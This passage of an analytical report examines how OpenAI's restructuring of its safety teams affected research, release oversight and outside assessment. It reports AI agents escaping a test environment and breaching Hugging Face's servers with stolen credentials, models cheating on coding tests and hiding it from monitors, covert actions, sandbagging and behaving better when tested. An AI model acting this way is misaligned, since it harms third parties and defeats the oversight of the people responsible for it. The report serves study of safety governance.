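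Ordinary departments did as well as separate units in only one case, when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. The same might be true of improving an existing safety test, because the people who run it would know what to improve, but there is no obvious team to take on a question that nobody is working on yet.

### What the Columbia investigators said about independence

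The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident as much to the culture and structure of NASA, the US space agency, as to the foam. The report is the most detailed evidence here on whether people can object to work led by those they depend on.

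After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990 government auditors found that local safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this problem still existed in 2003.

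By then the shuttle programme decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set standards, decide on every request to waive them and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, according to the text Spaceflight Now published.

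The investigation also supports part of the case for integration. During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the team had good leadership and the right expertise, but its assignment was vague and it had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board called this lack of connection "the single most compelling reason why communications were so poor". The team had done its own analysis but couldn't get the managers to act on its concerns.

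In the examples the board preferred, the people responsible for safety were independent but also involved in the technical work. In the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, the engineers responsible for technical requirements were also responsible for safety, but they did not report to managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy's nuclear ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

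The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checked rockets for the US Air Force. Those launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the independent checks for the lower rate, but the rockets, budgets and customers may also have differed, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the checks.

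The board chose its comparison organizations because they had good safety records, and did not look for independent safety offices that had failed. Rockets and reactors also have established engineering standards that an independent office can enforce, while AI labs are still working out many of theirs. The Columbia investigation is therefore strong evidence against letting a programme pay for and overrule its own safety checks, but weaker evidence about where to put researchers whose job is to discover what those checks should cover.

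### What to look for in the labs' record

These arguments lead to predictions that outsiders could test, at least partly, against what labs publish.

If deadlines crowd out exploration, people in merged teams will probably start fewer exploratory projects when their lab is releasing models frequently, and separate teams will probably be less affected. Project start dates would be better evidence than publication dates, because a paper can appear long after its authors have moved to launch work. If rewards are the main problem, researchers will probably shift from questions without a benchmark or pass mark to questions with one, even where the number of papers does not change.

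Defenders of integration argue that it lets safety researchers improve training. If they are right, merged teams should begin studying new models earlier in training, and system cards should describe training changes that safety researchers proposed. If a lab can give no examples after a year or two, the argument will look much weaker.

It is harder to test whether researchers become less willing to object. A lab may have no recorded objections because its models are excellent or because its staff are afraid to speak up. One partial test is to compare how often safety researchers publish findings that embarrass their employer, before and after their reporting line changes.

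All these comparisons have to allow for the pace of releases. According to Chen, release cycles were already getting shorter when OpenAI merged its teams, so a fall in exploratory research after July 2026 could have happened under the old structure too. A fairer test would compare labs that release models at similar rates but organize their researchers differently.

In a hybrid arrangement, a lab could keep a separate exploratory team and lend its members to model-building teams for, say, six months at a time. The Navy's reactor programme similarly rotates headquarters staff into field posts. Under the multitask model, rotation is likely to fail if the borrowing manager decides the researcher's next promotion, because the researcher then has a reason to concentrate on launch work. Rotation should preserve exploratory research only if the home team controls its members' promotions and they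 return on schedule, even when a release is late. A lab could publish how many return on schedule. If most stay with the model-building teams, the lab is gradually merging the exploratory team into them.

Google DeepMind's 2024 arrangement, with separate teams under one senior manager, resembles the design that succeeded most often in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample. If their finding applies to safety research, the exploratory team is likely to keep its staff and computing power through periods of frequent Gemini releases. A merged team that reserves a fixed share of its time for exploration would likely do equally well at first. Once releases require more than the rest of its time, the team will probably give up the reserved share, unless its manager needs permission from someone with no launch date to meet.

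## What became of the research after its teams were dissolved?

OpenAI's publications allow a partial test of these predictions. Several projects under way when the company closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness had a recognizable subject and named researchers, so readers can look for both in later work. The economists' programme grew, and alignment researchers kept publishing, sometimes on the questions Superalignment had set out to answer. Other research turned into work on product launches, moved to outside organizations or stopped appearing publicly.

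### The economists under Ronnie Chatterji

OpenAI named Chatterji its first chief economist on 22 October 2024, the day before Brundage announced that AGI Readiness would end. OpenAI (2024) gave him a remit that covered growth, job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. It hoped his research would help governments and others "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and prepare for the difficulties. It also expected the work to help it serve software developers and help businesses grow.

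AGI Readiness had asked whether the world was prepared for more capable AI. Preparation was only part of Chatterji's remit, which also had a commercial purpose from the start. Complaints that the research was drifting came later.

The economists did not join a product group with launch dates to meet, but their new reporting line led to an executive who had reasons to care how a study of job losses would look. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relayed a Wired report. Lehane is known for managing political and corporate crises.

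*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the team's best-known early paper, was a descriptive study that sorted messages by topic. It found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression made up small shares. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, which no outside economist could have obtained without the company's help.

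OpenAI's summary of the study went further than the data. OpenAI wrote that wider use of ChatGPT underscored its belief that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", but a study of what people type into a chatbot can't establish a right to use one. The research could serve as advocacy without anyone altering a result, because OpenAI only had to attach a policy conclusion to it.

### Tom Cunningham's complaint

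Tom Cunningham, the paper's second author, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to his résumé, he moved from data science to economic research there in 2024, so he may have briefly belonged to AGI Readiness before the economists changed managers.

Wired reported in December 2025 that he had criticized the team's direction in an internal farewell message. Outlets that relayed the story differ on how strongly he put it. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo reported that he wrote the team was already more or less functioning as that arm.

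Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing unfavourable findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and preferred to highlight benefits. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identified a paper the company had blocked or a result it had changed.

Both outlets also blamed the conflict for at least two departures. But later in its article, eWeek said only that another team member had left in recent months, which it took as a sign of wider unease. That does not establish why the second person resigned.

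Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He wrote that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was also "an actor in the world" that had put AI there.

This argument is sensible if it means that a company whose product may put people out of work should do more than count the lost jobs. But if researchers have to wait until the company has a remedy to offer, the worst findings will take longest to come out, because those problems have no easy remedy. Kwon denied that any subject was off limits, but he did not dispute that OpenAI's position in the market should affect how its economists approached a subject.

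Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the research covered possible disruption as well as benefits. The complaint was about which findings OpenAI published, not the size of its team, and a larger team can still publish selectively.

### What the economists published next

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's team was not forbidden to discuss job losses came four months after Wired's story. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) examined 921 US occupations and put 18% of jobs, or about 27 million, at relatively high risk of automation in the near term.

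Richmond started from an earlier measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Pamela Mishkin, who led the economists when they belonged to AGI Readiness, was one of the OpenAI researchers who helped create that measure in a 2023 paper. That paper examined which jobs AI could affect, while Richmond examined which ones it would affect soon and argued that exposure to AI was too blunt a measure to tell.

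Richmond refined it by adding two more questions. Does the job still need a person for physical, legal or personal reasons? If AI makes the work cheaper, will customers buy enough more of it to keep people employed?

| Group | Exposed to AI | Person still needed | Demand grows enough | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Yes | Weakly | No or unclear | 18% |
| Will reorganize | Yes | Strongly | No | 24% |
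| Could grow | Yes | Varies | Yes | 12% |
| Less immediate change | No clear pattern | Varies | Varies | 46% |

The employment forecast for a job can reverse depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If AI lets a worker produce each unit with 10% less labour, the price might fall by 10% too. If customers then buy 4% more, the work takes 1.04 × 0.9 = 0.936 of the original labour, a fall of about 6%. If they buy 15% more, it takes 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 of the original labour, so employment rises by 3.5%.

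OpenAI had no survey of how customers would respond to lower prices in 921 occupations, so Richmond asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate the responses and judge which jobs still needed people. The model's answers are weak evidence, though their errors needn't favour the company. Richmond compared its estimates for teachers, 0.3 to 0.45, with a published figure of 0.72 from Wisconsin. The model's lower estimates imply that demand grows less when prices fall, and therefore that more jobs are lost.

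The presentation was more reassuring than the table. The groups facing some loss of employment add up to 42% of jobs, and the group that could grow is less than a third of that size. Kollmeyer, writing for MarketWatch, presented the study as a rebuttal of gloomier forecasts and reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. She added that those jobs were more likely to be reorganized or to expand than to be lost outright, but Richmond had put the jobs likely to reorganize or expand in separate groups.

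Chatterji's introduction also shows how close research and advocacy had become. He presented the team's data alongside OpenAI's policy proposals, including *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, as ways to inform the debate about jobs. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, called that document marketing copy presented as policy. OpenAI's document proposed, for example, helping workers start companies by using AI to handle overheads, but stated no role for government in doing so. Salvaggio's criticism is fair for that proposal, but he was not reviewing Richmond's study, which readers can judge on its own methods.

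The economists' list of topics has meanwhile grown closer to AGI Readiness's old concerns. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* includes layoffs, the distribution of economic power, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, among the team's topics. Campbell testified that AGI Readiness had also worried about concentrations of power. The economists' example for these topics was a paper about how AI agents affect work, so it is too early to say that they have taken up the question of power.

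In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists, with a first cohort of 14 projects from universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia. OpenAI called the research independent but said that projects would have defined milestones and go through "review processes". It did not say in the announcement whether reviewers could stop a paper or only protect users' privacy. If researchers in the cohort publish results that embarrass the company, Cunningham's complaint will look less serious, at least as a description of the programme now.

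### Levels of AI, agents and digital sentience

When Brundage left, he still hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI on levels of AI. The company had shown its staff a five-level scale in July 2024. From lowest to highest, the levels were chatbots, systems that solve problems at a human level, agents, systems that make new inventions, and AI that can do an entire organization's work. OpenAI planned to share the scale more widely, according to a Bloomberg source cited by The Decoder.

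Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities." Some people familiar with the paper thought it could complicate negotiations with Microsoft, whose contract gave it less access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. A published scale would have made the timing of such a declaration easier to dispute. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back for this reason. It called the levels an early attempt at classification and said it was concentrating on empirical ways to measure progress.

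OpenAI does not appear to have published a version since. Disbanding AGI Readiness removed the people with the most reason to press for publication, but the Microsoft contract would have been an obstacle even if the team had survived. Google DeepMind published its own levels of AGI in 2023, so the subject was not too sensitive for a frontier lab. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, builds on those levels with a framework for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities.

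OpenAI did publish an empirical measure, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped construct the tasks, and the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so *GDPval* is the closest thing to a public measure of its progress. Tejal Patwardhan had run Preparedness day to day, and neither Chatterji nor Cunningham was an author, so the work came from people who test models. It measures what a model can do but doesn't address what a company or government should have ready by the time models can do it.

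Research on governing AI agents had produced a paper before the team closed, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). In it, Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage, Campbell and colleagues recommended that agents ask for approval before consequential actions, that software monitor them automatically, and that people always be able to shut them down. Agents barely worked when the paper appeared, but by 2026 its proposals had become conditions for a release, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes continued without asking permission.

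OpenAI therefore still works on part of this question, and with far more urgency. The rest of the paper was about how developers, businesses that deploy agents, and users should divide responsibility for harm. That work has no obvious successor at OpenAI, which now writes mostly about safeguards for its own agents.

Tests for dangerous capabilities survived most easily because the Preparedness Framework requires them. Research on digital sentience survived least easily, since no release depends on knowing whether a model could have experiences. Joanne Jang, who then led Model Behavior, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was prioritizing how conscious its models seem to users. That question concerns product design and people's attachment to the product, whereas Campbell had worked on whether a model actually has experiences.

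Campbell continued her research at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, after the work lost its place at OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic, a rival lab, let Eleos examine Claude Opus 4 before release.

### Alignment research after Superalignment

In June 2024, a few weeks after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI researchers published two studies that came out of its work, one of GPT-4's internal workings and the other on training a model to find mistakes in computer code. Leike co-wrote both, although he had already left. The papers finished the old team's projects, so they are little evidence of what its successors chose to do.

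Work from 2025 is better evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they act. Some cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and their reasoning often stated this explicitly. A weaker model given the reasoning caught far more cheating than one given only the actions.

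The researchers then penalized the model for the reasoning the monitor flagged. At first this reduced the cheating, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. The researchers recommended that developers leave the written reasoning alone, even if it is unfit to show to users, because penalizing it could destroy evidence of cheating.

This is close to Superalignment's original question of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. Two of the authors, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had also co-written the team's December 2023 paper on that subject. At least five of that paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024, so the research continued with some of the same people but without most of its leaders.

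In 2025, OpenAI took up another part of the agenda with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that its users need. They taught two models written rules against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. For one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

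The researchers did not claim to have solved the problem. The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement may be a reaction to the test. The researchers investigated why the 0.4% figure might be misleading, though a company interested only in getting its next release approved could have published the figure without doing so.

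*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes research even further from a product. Gao and colleagues trained small models with most of their internal connections removed, so that people could trace how the models reached an answer. Such models are too inefficient to release as products.

These papers show that exploratory research can continue after a lab closes a team. OpenAI was still paying for open-ended alignment work more than a year after it dissolved Superalignment, and former members of the team did some of that work. The monitoring research also supports the argument for integration, because it depended on access to models in training and monitoring later became one of the company's main safeguards for its agents.

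OpenAI kept much of the research, but the later papers are separate projects and don't amount to the automated alignment researcher that the Superalignment team had set out to build. The team was preparing for systems much smarter than people, whereas the papers mostly study current models. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only while the reasoning is honest enough and clear enough for the monitor to understand, which may not hold for far more capable systems.

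### What moved outside, and what it cost

Part of Superalignment's agenda went to Anthropic. When Leike joined in May 2024, he said that his new team would continue the mission and listed three subjects, all from his old team: helping people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge, learning from weak supervision, and automating alignment research. He and Collin Burns, another former member of Superalignment, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) with Wen, Ankner and others. They trained models on labels the models had generated themselves. On several tasks this worked as well as training on correct answers, so the method would be useful where nobody knows the correct answers.

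Leike moved from OpenAI to another frontier lab, so the field kept some of the expertise OpenAI lost. He still had access to a frontier lab's models and chips, and he still worked under its publication review and commercial pressures.

One of the subjects Brundage planned to study in 2024 was how a company can prove that it is acting safely without revealing its secrets, a problem he compared with verifying arms control agreements. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier labs. An employee of one of those labs would have had trouble arguing credibly for such audits. In his 2024 post, Brundage had complained that warnings about fast progress "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

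The same post gives a good example of what outsiders miss. People inside frontier labs had come to understand that a model performs better with more computing power when answering a question, not only during training. This affects any policy that regulates AI by the size of the training run. Outside researchers had been working on such policy without this knowledge, and Brundage wrote that public analysis of the consequences had begun only recently.

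He wasn't very worried about losing access, since he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use. His view was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now. By September 2026 OpenAI was reserving Astra's advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, so independent researchers could no longer learn what the model could do just by subscribing.

Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR is the clearest example of a researcher giving up private data for the freedom to publish whatever he finds. At OpenAI he had studied 1.5 million private conversations. At METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he works on measuring AI capabilities and modelling recursive self-improvement. In August 2026 he and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity to examine whether AI had sped them up.

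Researchers also move into the labs. One left METR for a new team at OpenAI because they thought they could model recursive self-improvement better there. They still advised most research engineers who wanted to do good to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic. The better place to work depends on the research question, and forecasting how quickly AI will improve AI research requires facts about the labs' operations that outsiders rarely see.

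### Why the record can't isolate the reorganizations

The different outcomes for alignment research and the levels paper are not enough to judge reorganization, because too much else changed. Many safety researchers had resigned before OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, so some of the missing work would probably not have been done under any structure. Complaints about publication review also began before the team closed.

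Funding also changed, sometimes for the better. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, committed $250 million to research on AI's economic effects, according to Afisha Daily's *OpenAI инвестирует 250 миллионов долларов в исследование влияния ИИ на экономику*. If economic research flourishes over the next few years, the move to Chatterji's team may have had little to do with it. The grants could also make it harder to find an economist who studies AI and has no financial connection to OpenAI.

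Shifts in what researchers study also matter. OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering in September 2024, four months after it dissolved Superalignment. The team could not have published the 2025 monitoring study before it was dissolved, because the models the study examined did not yet exist. If Superalignment had survived, it might have made the same discoveries, made them sooner or pursued something else.

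The pressure also affected researchers outside the safety teams. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who joined OpenAI in 2019, left because he thought risky fundamental research was no longer possible there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He blamed the company's emphasis on commercial measures such as user growth, and said that competition was pushing researchers throughout the industry towards short-term gains. If he was right, exploratory safety research may have suffered for the same reason as other exploratory research, and a separate safety team would have protected it only if the team also had a protected budget.

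A fair comparison would require records of the projects that researchers proposed, started and abandoned under each structure, and labs publish almost none of these. Outsiders know about the levels paper because Brundage mentioned it while he was leaving and someone later described it to a reporter. If the same team had dropped a project without telling anyone, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had ever thought of it.

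## Who checks a release when no separate team does?

OpenAI has published its rules for release decisions, so outsiders know more about how it checks a release than about the research it has dropped. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigned duties to a committee, executives and the board, but not to any named safety team. The reported end of the Preparedness team in July 2026 therefore changed little in the written procedure.

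### From a test result to a decision

| Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and write up the results | Probably the research leaders for each subject and their staff, under Saachi Jain | Inferred |
| Review the results and recommend what to do | Safety Advisory Group | Written policy |
| Decide whether to release the model | The chief executive or someone he designates | Written policy |
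| Review the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Written policy |
| Reverse the decision | The board | Written policy |

Before deploying any model the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower checks, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

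For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

OpenAI did not specify in the framework who writes either report. The most likely authors are the subject leads under Jain, whom the company described to The Next Web, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

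The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its role in the procedure suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decision within the group. Its recommendations are meant to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Executives can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". The group has the final say only when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

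If an executive overruled the group, there would still be some record of it. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the policy.

The Columbia investigators objected that the shuttle programme decided its own safety margins. OpenAI's procedure is open to a similar objection until it reaches the board. If the newsletter aidatumpoint described the reporting lines correctly, the people who probably write the risk findings report through Jain and Mia Glaese to the executive in charge of research. The advisory group consists of company leaders chosen by other company leaders.

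The board committee is more independent. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. But company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, so its members get some of their information from the people whose decisions they review. They can demand further reports, but they first have to know that something is missing.

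July's changes probably affected the first step most, because Jain or the advisory group now has to compare the findings on different subjects. The framework also includes five "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet test for at every release. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model can do this, a reassuring score on any of the other tests means little. The advisory group is supposed to receive regular reviews of these categories, but it isn't public who has prepared them since July.

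The written procedure may also be out of date, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, still referred readers to the 2025 decision rules. It also listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes, separately from the Head of Safety Systems. The next edition may help show whether the Head of Preparedness post still exists.

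### Did reorganization lead to the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Judging by the dates, the breach was probably not connected to OpenAI's reorganization of its safety teams that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Wired reports that OpenAI has merged its safety teams into research |
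| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this |

The reported change to Preparedness came after the attack, so it can't have caused the attack. The merger came shortly before the attack and could have caused it only if new managers weakened the test environment or its monitoring very soon after taking over, or old managers neglected them while changing jobs. That is possible, since OpenAI has not published the merger's exact date, but the company's account suggests that the weaknesses were older.

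Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it considered the riskiest work. Afterwards it isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. These changes show where the company thought its defences were weak, although it presented them as repairs and not as a formal list of causes.

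OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken two and a half hours to stop the run, as they did after September's alert, they would have stopped it more than a day before the breach. The company designed the system after the attack and ran the replay itself, so the result may overstate how well the system works, but it is still good evidence that wider monitoring could have prevented the breach.

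Another part of the explanation was that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Before it reorganized the teams, OpenAI had warned of a similar danger in the 2025 framework, writing that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring".

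California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested this allegation. If it is true, the same culture might explain both the thin monitoring and the reorganizations, without one having caused the other.

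Earlier changes are a more plausible cause. Preparedness had changed heads repeatedly, so a gap in monitoring could have gone unnoticed between them. But no published account connects the leadership changes to such a gap. To test this, outsiders would need to know who was responsible for monitoring test runs before July 2026 and whether anyone had asked to extend that monitoring.

The release procedure might not have caught the problem either, because most of it applies to models that OpenAI is about to deploy, and the agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release.

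### What outside assessors can see

External assessors could provide some of the independence that OpenAI's procedure lacks, because they don't report to the people who ship its models. How useful they are depends on what the company lets them examine and publish.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed how difficult outside review can be. Two people from METR and a researcher from another organization had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent organization is suing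 OpenAI, but the investigators themselves made these criticisms.

People familiar with the inquiry told The Wall Street Journal that its scope had at times caused friction inside OpenAI. OpenAI said Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried the Journal's report. That concern is reasonable because the company's designs are very valuable. But Glaese was responsible for both research and safety, so the same executive had to protect the company's secrets and help outsiders find its mistakes.

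Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also worked inside OpenAI for the pilot review that found weaknesses in its monitoring. According to the Hindustan Times report, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Readers of the public version can't tell whether the missing parts were trade secrets, security details or findings that would embarrass the company.

In October Anthropic announced broader terms, agreeing to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. Its employees should share information with METR staff unless it falls into certain categories, such as model designs, which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking. An assessor can follow an unexpected lead by asking another employee, without first getting that employee added to a list.

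Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outside access. The company announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
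| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves its access in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced a six-person team for a four-month pilot. Transluce described a six-week stay in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI may release new models soon after either group finishes.

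Apollo published the clearest terms on what it can report. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. According to the terms that thezvi quoted, Apollo can't publish something it learned only by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These rights should make it harder for OpenAI to hide bad results by redacting them, but they don't help with problems that Apollo never hears about.

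Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's copy of the NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list.

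The assessors may cover part of the gap between OpenAI's subject leads. Apollo examines whether a model would work against its developers, which matters for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But the assessors visit temporarily to examine agreed subjects, and OpenAI has not announced that any of them can delay a release. A team of employees could raise a concern the day it arose and keep asking about it for years. The assessors also need employees willing to tell them where to look, and by November OpenAI had dismissed one of those who had.

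### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni also helped investigate the attack. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They argued that developers should preserve this view of how AI agents make decisions.

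That summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni told the Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized the two to speak about it.

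On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

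Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied giving confidential information to The Information. All three researchers denied sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

They say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express (2026).
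- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- Wang wrote that OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately, according to Financial Express.

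Korbak believed the real reason for the firings was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged critical debate about safety. They would not discuss individual cases further. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for work, but that its use was not the only reason for the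 firings. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI did not object to the email access itself in Wang's case, but did not say what it did object to.

Much of the sequence is undisputed. OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, and the researchers do not deny using Signal. The company investigated a leak and then fired all three at once. The dispute is over whether they broke a clear rule and whether that was why OpenAI fired them.

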